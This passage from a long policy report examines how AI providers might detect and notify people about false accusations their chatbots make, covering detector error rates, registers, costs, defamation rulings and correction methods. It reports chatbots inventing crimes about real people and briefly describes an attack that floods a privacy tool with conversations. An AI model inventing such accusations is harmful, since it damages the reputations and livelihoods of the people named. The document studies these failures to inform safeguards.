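| Three flagged repeats, if the detector errs at random | 5,000 | 11,400 | 30% |
| Three flagged repeats, if it always errs on the same statements | 5,000 | 999,900 | 0.5% |
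| All serious claims, true or false | 9,000,000 | 9,900,000 | 48% |

#### A second check

A second detector with the same accuracy would remove 99% of the false alarms if its errors were unrelated to those of the first, but the two would probably share some weaknesses. For example, both might flag the plot of a crime novel as an accusation against its author. If a tenth of the first detector's false alarms always triggered the second, the share of correct alarms would fall from 45% to about 7%.

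96% of the alarms would still be false at the error rates Obeso and colleagues measured for Claude with web search. Those rates apply to individual details in passages based on Wikipedia, so the result for whole claims about private people could be worse.

#### Waiting for repeats

Some false claims recur. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* suggests one reason, that a model can memorise a falsehood it invented. Counting repeats is technically feasible, since Clio already groups similar conversations and discards groups below a minimum size. However, a notification system would have to keep the names that Clio tries to remove.

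The table assumes that 5,000 false claims appear ten times each and another 50,000 appear once. The provider sends a notice only after its detector has flagged the same claim three times. The provider would catch nearly all of the repeated claims and none of those that appear once. If harmless statements also appeared ten times each and the detector's errors were random, it would flag very few of them three times.

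But if something about a statement makes the detector flag it wrongly, the detector will probably do so every time. In the worst case, waiting for repeats would be no better than using one detector alone. Waiting would also favour famous people, because users ask about them more often. Laura can lose the flat because of a single answer, and if strangers ask about her once a month, the third answer would come at least two months after the first.

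#### Notifying people of all serious claims

Suppose 1 in 100 of the outputs makes a serious claim about someone, true or false. If a detector looked only for seriousness, about 48% of its flags would be correct, and the provider would no longer need to know whether the claims were true. But the provider would send almost twice as many notices, about 18.9 million, and only one in 210 would concern a false claim.

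Such a low share would make individual letters useless, because people would soon stop opening them. The low share would matter less if each person had a list they could check when they liked. Laura could skim 20 true statements about her career and notice the one about theft.

A false alarm also does less damage if the provider uses the detector to withhold a doubtful sentence instead of sending a notice. At a 1% false alarm rate, one answer in a hundred would lose a harmless sentence, and nobody would receive an alarming message. Obeso and colleagues showed that a probe can detect a high risk of invention and make the model decline to answer. Withholding sentences would probably prevent more harm than sending notices. But it can't help people when the detector misses a false claim about them or when strangers have already read one.

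### Reaching the person

A system that identifies the right Laura Kemp still needs a way to reach her. It could use a register that people join in advance, look up her contact details, or offer a page where people can ask about claims made about them.

| Method | Whom it reaches | What the provider needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A register that people join | People worried enough to sign up | Proof of identity, and details that separate namesakes | A leak of the register |
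| Contact details that the provider looks up | Almost anyone, including people who suspect nothing | A current address for the right person | A namesake receives the notice |
| A page where a verified person can ask | People who think of checking | A stored record of flagged claims | Namesakes see each other's claims |

#### A register: YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube already runs a large register of this kind for faces. Its likeness detection tool searches newly uploaded videos for AI-generated or altered versions of people who have signed up. The tool began as a pilot for well-known creators in 2025 and opened to all adult creators in May 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). In September, YouTube extended the tool to voices (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*).

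To enrol, a person must own or manage a YouTube channel and submit a government ID and a short video of their face. Verification can take up to five days. YouTube turns the video into a mathematical template and compares it with the faces in each new upload. Matches go into a list that the person can sort by number of views. YouTube keeps the template, the video and the person's legal name for up to three years after they last signed in, unless they leave earlier. It says it immediately discards scans of anyone who has not enrolled.

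YouTube's deepfake detection tool shows that a provider can screen an enormous volume of material for particular people without identifying everyone else, and that people can use a system with many false alarms if it puts the alarms in a list. Genuine footage of enrolled people can appear among the matches. In Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026), a YouTube executive says that most matches are "fairly benign", and the company reports that creators asked it to remove relatively few.

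The identity check prevents a stalker from enrolling as someone else, but it also puts people off. TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its industry-first likeness detection tool* reports that the ID requirement "hasn't gone down well with creators". Even fewer people would probably enrol in a register of text claims. Creators earn money from their faces and know that people fake them, while Laura has no particular reason to expect a chatbot to call her a thief.

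Text is also harder to match to a person than video. A face usually belongs to one person, but Laura shares her name with others, so she would have to supply more details, perhaps including her date of birth. Each added detail would improve the matching but make a leak more harmful.

Low enrolment could matter more than any error in detection. Suppose the system recognises 99% of names, matches 80% of them to the right person, and achieves the 64% and 81% detection rates from the tests described above. It would correctly flag about 41 of every 100 false claims. If one in ten affected people had enrolled, about four of the 100 claims would lead to a notice, and even perfect detection would raise that to only ten. The matching and enrolment figures are guesses, and the detection rates come from different tasks.

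#### Looking people up

Of these methods, only looking up contact details could reach someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen without any action on his part. It is also the riskiest, because a notice sent to the wrong Laura Kemp could reveal another woman's criminal record. Even finding a phone number doesn't establish whose it is. Magnussen and Böhme point out that software can recognise a phone number without being able to determine whether it belongs to a person or a business.

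Scammers would also copy the notices. An unexpected email that says an AI system has called you a thief and asks you to click a link looks like a scam. The provider could reduce this problem by contacting only account holders and showing them the notice when they sign in. It would still have to work out which account holder the claim was about.

#### A page where people can ask

A page for verified people would avoid unexpected messages. Laura could check it before applying for a flat, as she might check her credit report before applying for a loan.

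The provider would have to store the flagged claims until someone asked about them. This record could create legal risk because, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains, someone who knowingly continues to publish a defamatory statement can be liable. The page and the register can also be combined, so that someone who has proved their identity once to check the page could agree to receive alerts from then on.

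#### Limiting disclosure with hashed names

A provider could run a register without holding a readable list of its members. A hash function turns a piece of text into a code of fixed length. The same text always produces the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. An independent organisation could run the register as follows:

1. Laura proves her identity to the organisation, which stores her email address and a code for each form of her name.
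2. When the provider flags a claim, it sends the organisation the code for the name and a reference number, but not the claim.
3. If the code matches one of Laura's, the organisation emails her the reference number.
4. Laura enters the number on the provider's website and reads the claim.

The organisation never sees the claim, and the provider does not learn that Laura is a member unless she chooses to look.

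Ordinary hashing protects names poorly, because anyone who steals the codes can hash every name in a telephone directory and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation would stop an outside thief from doing this. But the provider and the organisation would both need the key, so either could still test whether a code belonged to a particular name.

Hashing also requires an exact match. "Laura Kemp" and "L. Kemp" produce unrelated codes, so Laura would have to register every version of her name. Two people named Laura Kemp would both receive the reference number, because their names produce the same code. The provider could ask for a home town before it shows the claim, but the hash doesn't show which of them the claim is about.

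### The conflict with users' privacy

YouTube searches videos that people have chosen to publish. A chatbot provider would be searching conversations that most users consider private, and a notice could tell someone that another person had been asking about them. The objection to notices has four premises:

1. Asking about a particular person can be sensitive in itself.
2. A notice about the answer can reveal that someone asked, and sometimes who.
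3. The affected person may use this knowledge against the user.
4. Users who expect this will stop asking questions that they have good reason to ask.

The first premise is clearly true in some cases. A woman might ask whether her husband's behaviour counts as abuse, a journalist might ask about a minister's hidden payments, or a patient might ask whether a surgeon has been sued. But many sensitive conversations name nobody else and would never trigger a notice. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 73 people about chatbots and personal advice. One participant had asked a chatbot how transitioning might affect their sexual orientation. They asked a chatbot because they were still in the closet. A system that looks for claims about named people would not have flagged that question.

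The second premise depends on how many people could have asked. A surgeon with thousands of patients couldn't tell which of them had asked, but the husband would know at once. The minister might not identify the journalist, but learning that anyone had asked about the payments could be enough to make him destroy evidence. Hiding the user's identity would therefore protect the patient but not the journalist's investigation.

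The third premise is strongest for the abused woman, who could face violence. Milder consequences are probably more common. One participant in the survey by Hobbs and colleagues said they would immediately break up with a partner who used AI to navigate their relationship. Another thought that seeking AI advice about intimacy or communication with a partner would be "invading the other person's consent". The second comment supports the affected person's side, because people also have an interest in what others tell a chatbot about them.

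Evidence for the fourth premise is indirect. A transgender survey participant avoided telling chatbots about his gender because he feared leaving a record that the government could use. Notices to third parties would probably discourage some users in the same way. But the survey was small and did not ask about notices, so it can't show how many people they would discourage.

Providers can still notify people, but a notice should reveal as little as possible about the user. The provider could send notices only after several users have received the claim, delay notices, or limit what they contain.

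#### Waiting for several users

If the provider notified people only after ten users had received a claim about them, they could not easily tell who those users were. This would work well for the surgeon and for claims in widely read search summaries. But claims about private people would rarely reach ten users, and private people have the fewest other ways of finding out.

The husband could also get round it by obtaining the same claim from nine accounts of his own. He would then learn from a notice that somebody else had received it too. Pham and colleagues describe a similar attack on Clio, in which someone creates many conversations about a target to reach the minimum group size.

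#### Delaying the notice

A provider could send all its notices on fixed dates, such as once every three months. Laura would then find it harder to connect a notice with the landlord who had just rejected her. The delay might also give the journalist time to publish and the abused woman time to leave, but the provider can't know how long either needs.

By then Laura would have lost the flat, though she could still prevent the next refusal. England and Tennessee generally allow one year for a defamation claim, and a three-month delay would use up a quarter of it. And no delay would help if only one person could have asked the question.

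#### Sending only the claim

A notice could state the claim and leave out the question, the date and everything about the user. If Laura read "Our system stated that you have a conviction for theft", she would know enough to object, but not whether a landlord, an employer or a neighbour had asked.

Sometimes the claim identifies the user anyway. If a notice told a husband that an AI system had described him as hitting his wife in the kitchen in March, he would know that she was the source. Limiting notices to claims that the model added would prevent this notice, because she supplied the claim herself. But if she asked whether her husband had a criminal record and the model invented an assault conviction, a notice about it could still make him suspect her.

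#### Testing the model instead

The provider could avoid most of this conflict by asking its models the same test questions about every enrolled person on a regular schedule, and notifying people only about the answers to those questions. A notice would then reveal nothing about users, because the provider would have run the test whether or not anyone had asked about that person.

These tests would share many of the weaknesses of outside sampling, and they wouldn't show whether anyone had read the claim. But the provider could score particular accusations directly instead of waiting for rare answers to appear. For private people, regular tests seem a better basis for notices than users' conversations. Conversations would be more useful for claims that have reached so many users that a notice wouldn't expose any of them.

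### What the provider cannot see

Even a provider that screened every conversation would miss many of its models' claims. Some services hide users' identities from the provider. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) reports that DuckAI, which gives people access to several companies' chatbots, removes users' IP addresses before forwarding their questions. A provider that receives ten questions this way may be unable to tell whether they came from ten people or one, so it could not reliably wait for ten users before acting.

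A provider also loses track of an answer once someone copies it. It might know that a user received an invented quotation attributed to Binns, but not that a clickbait website published it. When a Reddit user repeated the false claim about Wolf River Electric, Google's records of its own answers would not have shown who read the post. A provider normally doesn't see what a recruiter or landlord decides after reading an answer, either.

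Developers cannot monitor models that people download and run on their own computers, because they never receive the outputs. They can only test these models before release. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes such tests for version 1.5 of Apertus, a Swiss open model. Its developers asked about private people and tried to make the model invent a lawsuit. The model usually refused to give information about the people, although the results varied considerably between names and languages. It also almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in a language with little training text. The developers judged these results better than those of other common open models and released the model. If someone now asks a downloaded copy about a neighbour in that language and receives an invented lawsuit, the developers will have no record of it and no way to know whom to notify.

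## What notification would cost and who has reason to pay

For each chatbot answer that names someone, a provider would spend roughly 0.1 to 2.4 cents on screening, checking suspicious answers and writing to the people they describe. Resulting lawsuits could cost far more. Under American defamation law, a provider that finds a false claim can be in a worse legal position than one that never checked.

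### An estimate per million outputs

If one million outputs name people and 100 of them contain a false consequential claim, a small model flags 10,089 outputs at the error rates used earlier. A larger model with web search narrows these to 1,652, of which about 73 contain such a claim. If human reviewers then discard nine-tenths of the remaining false alarms, the provider sends about 230 notices.

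The prices below are list prices from 2025. The times, wages and response rates are guesses.

- **Screening:** In the low case, GPT-5 nano reads 500 tokens (word fragments) per output at $0.05 per million. In the high case, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reads 2,000 tokens at $0.10 per million. Both write a short verdict at $0.40 per million tokens.
- **Closer check:** One web search at $10 per thousand and a brief reading by Claude Haiku 4.5 cost 1.75 cents. Five searches and a long reading by Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 23 cents.
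- **Human review:** A reviewer spends two minutes at $15 an hour, or 15 minutes at $40 an hour.
- **Delivery:** The provider sends an email, or a letter costing $1.
- **Identity check:** The payment company Stripe charges $1.50 to check an ID and a selfie. One recipient in ten responds in the low case and half do in the high case.
- **Replies:** Each response takes ten minutes at $15 an hour, or an hour at $40.

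| Step | Number | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1,000,000 | $29 | $220 |
| Closer check | 10,089 | $177 | $2,320 |
| Human review | 1,652 | $826 | $16,520 |
| Delivery | 230 | Under $1 | $230 |
| Identity check | 23 or 115 | $35 | $173 |
| Replies | 23 or 115 | $58 | $4,600 |
| Total | | About $1,100 | About $24,100 |

Human review makes up about 70% of the total cost in both cases. The number of reviews depends mostly on the first detector's false alarm rate, so that assumption matters more than any price. If the rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the totals would drop to about $200 and $4,700, a much larger saving than cheaper models would bring.

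Skipping the human review would save about $260 in the low case. It would add about $14,400 in the high case, because people would write in about false alarms that reviewers would have removed.

A duty to report every serious claim, true or false, would need neither the closer check nor the reviewers, but it would produce 18,900 notices per million outputs. If a tenth of the recipients responded, the low total would rise to about $7,600. If people could instead check a list when they liked, and only 1% wrote in, the low total would be about $790.

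The table leaves out the cost of finding the outputs that name people, on the assumption that ordinary name-recognition software does it for almost nothing. That software misses some unusual names. If the provider ran the small model on every output instead, and one output in 100 named a person, screening alone would cost $2,900 to $22,000.

OpenAI said in July 2025 that people sent ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day. If one answer in 100 named someone, monitoring those answers would have cost between $10 million and $220 million a year. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, so even the high figure would have been less than 2% of it. The estimate excludes the cost of engineers, lawyers and damages.

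### Testing enrolled people instead

An outside service that runs the 2,900-query check on one person would pay about $6 a round for short answers at GPT-5's list price, or about $58 if each answer involved a web search. Quarterly rounds without search would cost $23 a year, and monthly rounds with search would cost about $700 a year.

Monitoring is far cheaper than outside testing for a private person. If strangers ask about Laura Kemp 50 times a year, monitoring those 50 answers costs between 6 cents and $1.20. Outside testing costs more because it requires generating thousands of answers that nobody else asked for. For a celebrity, testing is cheaper because its cost stays the same however many people ask. The two cost about the same for someone whose name comes up in 20,000 to 30,000 answers a year.

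Providers could test more cheaply than outsiders by scoring accusations directly. Scoring 100 accusations in 11 wordings each, for Laura's name and each of ten invented names, would take 12,100 short sentences, or about 242,000 tokens. That would cost 30 cents at GPT-5's price for reading text. The low price is another reason, besides protecting users' privacy, to prefer this kind of test for private people.

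### Data breaches and credit reports

Companies already pay to notify people after data breaches. In IBM's 2025 survey, the average breach cost $4.44 million, including $390,000 for notification. The notification figure includes letters, calls, outside experts and dealings with regulators. The largest breaches in the survey involved about 114,000 records, so notification cost at least $3.40 per record on average. The estimate above is similar, at between 40 cents and $22 per notice for delivery, identity checks and replies.

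The comparison with data breaches holds only for sending the notices. A company that loses a customer database has a list of the people in it and usually their addresses, and it doesn't have to decide which Laura Kemp a record describes or whether the record is true. A breach is also a single event, whereas a chatbot produces new claims every day.

Companies also have their own reasons to look for breaches, because an intruder can steal from them or shut down their systems. A false claim about a stranger doesn't harm the AI provider in these ways.

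Credit reporting is a closer comparison, since agencies handle claims about people continuously and investigate disputes. Reviews can become very cheap when nobody pays for quality. The National Consumer Law Center reported in 2009 that Equifax was paying a contractor in the Philippines 57 cents per dispute letter. The low case above assumes 50 cents per review, so its reviews may be no better than Equifax's.

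Credit reporting is a poor comparison because a report brings in far more revenue than an AI answer. An employer may pay tens of dollars for a background report, which leaves room to cover compliance costs. A 150-word answer from GPT-5 sells for about 0.2 cents. Monitoring would add roughly half that price in the low case and twelve times that price in the high case, though only for answers that name people.

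It is also unclear who would pay. A landlord asking about Laura gains nothing if she receives a notice, and may prefer that she doesn't. Laura would gain, but she has no reason to buy protection against a claim she has never heard of. That leaves the provider, whose main reason to pay would be to avoid legal liability.

### When knowing makes a provider liable

Liability for defamation often depends on what the defendant knew. A newspaper that prints an accusation it knows to be false is more likely to be held liable than one that makes an honest mistake. This rule can discourage companies from monitoring what their chatbots say, since a record that a claim is probably false may later help the affected person in court.

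Notices also lead to lawsuits. Suppose a provider's systems make false claims about 1,000 people, and notices raise the number who find out and sue from one to 20. If each case costs the provider $100,000, notices add $1.9 million, or $1,900 per affected person. Finding a real claim and sending the notice costs about $15 to $330. The lawsuit figures are invented, and an early notice might prevent some of the harm that people sue over, but a provider could easily conclude that the added lawsuits would cost more than finding the claims and sending the notices.

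A provider could also use the same detector to withhold doubtful claims about people without notifying them. Withheld claims can't defame anyone because no user sees them, so even a provider that takes false claims seriously has more reason to build a filter than to send notices.

#### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the lawsuit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had told the journalist Frederick Riehl, falsely, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation. The court gave three separate reasons for its decision:

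1. Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things, had seen its warnings and did not believe the answer, so it did not convey "actual facts" to him.
2. Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault.
3. He conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

Only the ruling on fault bears directly on monitoring. To prove negligence, Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and that OpenAI had done less. He produced no evidence of either, but argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make mistakes. The court replied that this reasoning would make a provider liable for every error, no matter how careful it had been.

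The court also treated Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), this required clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that they were likely to be. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not rebut this testimony.

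The ruling therefore gives providers a reason to reduce errors in general and to document that work, but no reason to search for particular false claims. If OpenAI's reviewers had marked the embezzlement story as false and ChatGPT had then repeated it, Walters would have had the kind of evidence he lacked.

The risk depends on when a claim was flagged and whether a person or an automatic system flagged it. Courts judge actual malice at the time of publication, so a flag raised after Riehl read the answer could count against the provider only if the claim was repeated later. An automatic flag would also be weak evidence if 96% of such flags were wrong. A human reviewer's decision would be much stronger evidence, so human review, the most expensive step in the estimate, is also the step most likely to create evidence against the provider.

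Most private people in the United States need to prove only negligence, but negligence depends partly on what other companies do. The law professor Goldman writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that OpenAI is so large that it essentially sets its own industry standard. As long as no major provider sends notices, Laura would struggle to show that a reasonable provider would send them.

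The result might differ if a reader believed the claim. Inforrm, a British media law blog, suggests that courts may give disclaimers less weight as people come to trust AI more. It also notes that English law requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to prove when only one sceptical person has read the statement. A provider's records could help the affected person here too by showing that many others read it.

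#### Starbuck's case against Google

Google relied on *Walters* when it asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss Robby Starbuck's lawsuit. Judge Adams refused on 24 July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Her ruling allowed Starbuck's allegations to proceed but did not decide whether any of them were true.

Google disputed publication, arguing that Starbuck had not identified who received the 22 outputs or in what circumstances. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name the recipients at this stage, relying partly on the chatbot's own figure of 2.8 million users and partly on the two people who had approached him. Delaware law does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement, so Riehl's disbelief, which helped OpenAI in Georgia, might not have mattered in Delaware. Starbuck will still have to prove later that someone else received the outputs.

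Google has a reason to keep good records as well as a reason to avoid them, because a log could show either that strangers read the accusations or that only Starbuck and his lawyers did. A provider that expects its systems to be mostly accurate has more to gain from logs than one that doesn't.

Both sides accepted for the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually show actual malice, meaning that the people at Google responsible for the outputs knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Google objected that his lawyers' letters had gone to its legal department and that the court did not know their contents. Adams replied that the letters might have identified the same 22 statements and reached people who could act on them. She also noted that refusing to retract a false statement can support an inference of actual malice.

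Her reasoning makes it risky for a provider to ignore a complaint, but it leaves the incentive from *Walters* largely in place until someone complains. If a letter to the legal department can be evidence of knowledge, so can an internal report that reviewers have found a false claim. The affected person can send the letter only after discovering the claim, whereas the provider creates the report itself.

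Starbuck also alleges, based on the chatbot's statements about itself, that Google deliberately designed its AI to harm people like him. Adams let this allegation stand for now as well, though she called the theory "sensational". If he had to rely on that theory alone, he would need much better evidence than those statements.

#### Munich

German law can hold someone responsible for a harmful statement even if they were not at fault. Ordinary search engines have long had an exception. Platforms are usually liable for other people's content only once they actually know of a violation and fail to act (SKW Schwarz, *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged*, 2026).

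The Munich Regional Court refused to apply this exception to the AI Overviews about the two publishers. Its reasons were:

- The Overviews answered the question in their own words and with their own structure.
- They made claims that none of the linked pages contained.
- Google chose to offer the feature and controlled its algorithms.
- The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims.

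Google said users could check the links. The court answered that a reader who sees a complete answer has no particular reason to check them, and that a chance to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it.

Ignorance protects a provider much less under this approach. Google can lose even if nobody there knew of the AI Overview, and the court thought Google could have compared the text with the linked pages. The law also required Google to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. A provider in that position has good reason to check a claim before showing it.

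A provider might still decide to wait until somebody complains. The publishers had already complained, so the court left open whether a duty to check an Overview's content starts only after a complaint. It also granted an injunction, not damages. Google faces a penalty of up to €250,000 if it repeats the claims, but the ruling doesn't make it pay for the times people already read them.

Google plans to appeal and says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). No appeal court seems to have ruled on the case by early December.

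#### Other German courts

Days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark and unfair competition case about searches for perfume imitations. The court noted that Google generates each answer afresh, so nobody can reliably reproduce it (LG Berlin II, 2026). According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court held that users understand the answers as summaries of other websites and declined to treat them as Google's own commercial statements. The case involved no false accusation against a person, but if courts applied the same reasoning to defamation, a provider would again have little reason to check its answers before a complaint arrived.

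A court in Aachen has since agreed with the Munich court. On 28 August 2026 a doctor learned from a colleague that Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers than an Overview, described him as suspended from his job and convicted of a crime. Both claims concerned another former professor. The doctor complained that day, but Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter on 15 September did not change that, and on 24 September the court ordered Google to stop making the claims.

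Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports that the court relied on both Google's responsibility for the answers and what the company knew after two complaints. The judges added that Google's own AI would have found the statements false if Google had given it the doctor's objections. Such a check would cost between 2 and 23 cents at the prices above.

The Aachen ruling creates a strong incentive to investigate a claim after a complaint. It is less clear how the court would have ruled if the doctor had sued without complaining first. Even in this case, which produced the most favourable ruling for affected people, the doctor learned of the claim by chance from a colleague, and notices are meant to remove that reliance on luck.

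Other cases also point towards liability. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes a Frankfurt case in which doctors failed to stop an Overview about surgery, though the court accepted that false AI answers could be unlawful. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) also cites rulings from Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which could settle part of the disagreement. But that case concerns unfair competition, so it may not decide how the law treats a false claim about a private person.

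### Changing the incentive

#### A safe harbour for providers that notify

American law has faced a similar problem. In 1991 a federal court ruled that the online service CompuServe was not liable for defamation in a newsletter it carried but did not review. In 1995 a New York court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy screened users' posts. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which lets services moderate posts without becoming liable for them. But Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, so it probably does not cover an accusation that a model invented.

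A new safe harbour could stop claimants from using a provider's monitoring records to prove what the provider knew, as long as it notified the affected person within 30 days and stopped repeating the claim. The Fair Credit Reporting Act makes a similar trade. Reporting agencies must show people their files, and in return people generally can't sue the agencies for defamation over what they learn that way, unless the agency acted with malice or intent to injure.

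Protecting the provider could hurt Laura. She might lose the flat, receive an email three weeks later and find that she can't use the best evidence for her lawsuit. A provider could also run a poor detector, send a few notices and still claim the protection.

A narrow version would limit this damage. It could protect only the provider's detection records, and only for claims the provider had reported to the person. Laura could still use the answer itself, the landlord's testimony and her own complaint. She would lose some evidence that she could have used if the provider had monitored voluntarily, but no provider seems to do so, and without monitoring that evidence would not exist.

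#### Liability without proof of knowledge

Lawmakers could instead make providers liable for false consequential claims regardless of what the providers knew. Providers would then gain nothing by avoiding that knowledge. They would also have to pay for the harm their errors cause, which currently falls on people who never chose to use the product.

Providers might respond by refusing to discuss people. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response when it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, two men it had made false claims about. A filter like this blocks true statements along with false ones and affects everyone who shares the name. Grünecker similarly warns that the Munich approach could encourage overly restrictive moderation.

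Providers would face the most pressure to block answers about private people, because a provider often has no source to prove a claim about them true. Many private people might welcome the block. But a patient could also lose an accurate answer about a surgeon whom several people have sued, and the surgeon would have a strong reason to request the block.

The Georgia court feared that liability for every mistake would make it impossible to operate a model like ChatGPT. Google made a similar argument about AI search in Munich, but the court found that Google had not substantiated it. Damages limited to proven losses would be easier for providers to bear than large fixed sums per error. But this kind of liability mainly gives them a reason to prevent errors. Once a stranger has read a false claim, notifying the affected person would alert them that they can sue, so the provider would need a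 separate reason to do it.

#### A duty for large providers or severe claims

A statute could require notices directly. It could apply only to large providers, much as the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It could also cover only a short list of claims, such as accusations of crime, sexual misconduct or professional fraud. A regulator could test compliance by enrolling volunteers, prompting a system until it made a false claim about one of them, and checking whether that person received a notice.

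Both limits would reduce the cost, but each excludes people who need protection. A hiring vendor with 50 corporate customers might score millions of applicants and still fall below a threshold based on the number of users. A threshold based on the number of people described would fit better.

Limiting the duty to severe claims creates a more serious problem, because notices about those claims can be the most dangerous to users. If a woman asked a model about her husband and the answer included an invented assault conviction, the law would require the provider to notify him, even if he was abusing her. An exception for dangerous cases would help only if the provider could recognise them, and she may not have mentioned any abuse. Basing the duty on regular tests of the model, rather than on users' conversations, would avoid this danger.

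#### A shared service funded by fees

Providers could also fund one independent service that enrols people, checks their identities and tests every major model. Laura would enrol once instead of finding each provider separately, much as she can order her free credit reports from one website.

At 30 cents a test, checking one person on ten models four times a year would cost $12. A million members would cost $12 million a year, plus $1.5 million for the first identity checks. If the participating providers together generated a trillion answers a year, a fee of $12 per million answers would cover the testing. Staff and replies would add to these costs. The service would have to use members' names in its queries, but it could hide them among the invented names it needs for comparison.

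Large providers could use the arrangement to their advantage. They would pay most of the fees and have the most staff to send to its committees, so they might write testing standards that suit their own systems. Courts could then treat those standards as the measure of reasonable care, extending Goldman's worry about OpenAI to the whole industry. Small companies might have to rebuild their products to pass tests that large providers helped design and could cite in their own defense.

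Charging by the number of answers would keep a newcomer's fees low. Affected people and regulators could hold most of the seats on the board. Charging people who release open models would be harder, because they may earn nothing from the models and can't count the answers. The service could still download and test those models, but other members would have to pay for it through their fees.

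## Whether a notified person can get the claim corrected

In August 2024 Microsoft's chatbot Copilot attributed a series of crimes to the German journalist Martin Bernklau, who had only covered them as a court reporter. The accusations disappeared after a data protection office contacted Microsoft, but returned three days later. A notice is much less useful if the provider can't keep the claim from returning.

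### The court reporter and the crimes he covered

Bernklau covered trials in Tübingen for decades and now writes a culture blog. He typed his name and home town into Copilot to see how his articles were doing online. The answers called him an escapee from a psychiatric institution, a convicted child abuser and a conman who preyed on the bereaved, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). In a German television report, transcribed on the video platform alugha, he reads out another answer that described him as a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker. Copilot also gave his address, his phone number and directions to his home. When he asked whether he was really a convicted father, it replied that it was unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family.

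heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that prosecutors rejected the court reporter's criminal complaint because no real person could count as the author of the accusations. He then turned to data protection officials, and the Bavarian office contacted Microsoft. When the accusations reappeared, he hired a lawyer. Microsoft referred journalists to its terms of use, which disclaimed liability for Copilot's answers.

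According to Futurism, Bernklau later said that his name seemed to be completely blocked, but that things had been "changing daily, even hourly, for three months". Ibrahim (2026) reports in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* that his legal action initially failed. The block stopped the accusations but also removed true information about him. Magnussen and Böhme note that readers and possible employers may no longer find his work, which could hurt a journalist's income and reputation.

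### What a provider can change

An organisation can correct a stored score or case summary once, and the record stays corrected. A chatbot generates each answer afresh, so its provider has to change something that affects future answers.

#### The pages a system retrieves

If a chatbot repeats an error from a web page, the affected person can ask the site to correct it. New pages can also help. After the German broadcaster SWR reported Bernklau's case, Copilot used that report to answer a question about him, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. But few people can count on a broadcaster to cover their case, and the system may retrieve other pages next time.

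A person can't fix a false AI claim by correcting its source if the source is already accurate. Bernklau's court reports were accurate, and he would have had to delete his own reports to keep Copilot from producing false claims from them. The articles about the other MacIsaac were accurate too. In such cases the affected person depends entirely on the provider for a correction. The Munich court likewise found that only Google could correct AI Overviews, according to Security Management.

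#### Filters and blocked names

A filter checks an answer before the user sees it. A narrow filter might look for Laura Kemp's name near words such as "theft" or "conviction", and remove only the sentence where they appear together. It will miss some wordings. Suppose the claim appears in 20% of answers about her and the filter catches it nine times out of ten, so that 2% of answers still contain it. If strangers ask about her 50 times a year, the chance that at least one answer contains the claim is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

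Blocking a person's name altogether, as ChatGPT did with Brian Hood's, works far better against the false claim but also removes true statements. According to heise online, OpenAI says its filtering would affect all information about a person, not just the false information. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, similarly expects liability to make answer engines stop naming businesses that they might confuse with others.

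A provider could let the affected person choose whether to have a block, but someone else with the same name might want the opposite.

#### Editing a fact

A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. Editing methods adjust some of these weights to replace one claim with another. For example, they could be used to make a model describe Bernklau as the reporter instead of the defendant.

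*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) found that edits succeeded 38.5% of the time when models had to write the whole answer themselves, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. The earlier tests had fed the model parts of the correct answer while grading it. The editing methods also failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row, and a provider with hundreds of millions of users could easily receive more than 1,000 valid complaints.

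#### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain text. It can appear to work in the laboratory and then fail in the finished product, because companies often round a model's weights before running it, to save memory. In the common 4-bit format, each weight can take only 16 values. *QUAIL* (2026), which applies unlearning to misinformation, describes the rounding for evenly spaced values:

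bin = ⌊(w − w_min) ÷ Δ⌋

Here w is the weight, w_min is the lowest value and Δ is the distance between neighbouring values. The brackets mean rounding down. If unlearning moves a weight by much less than Δ, the weight usually stays in the same bin, and rounding erases the change.

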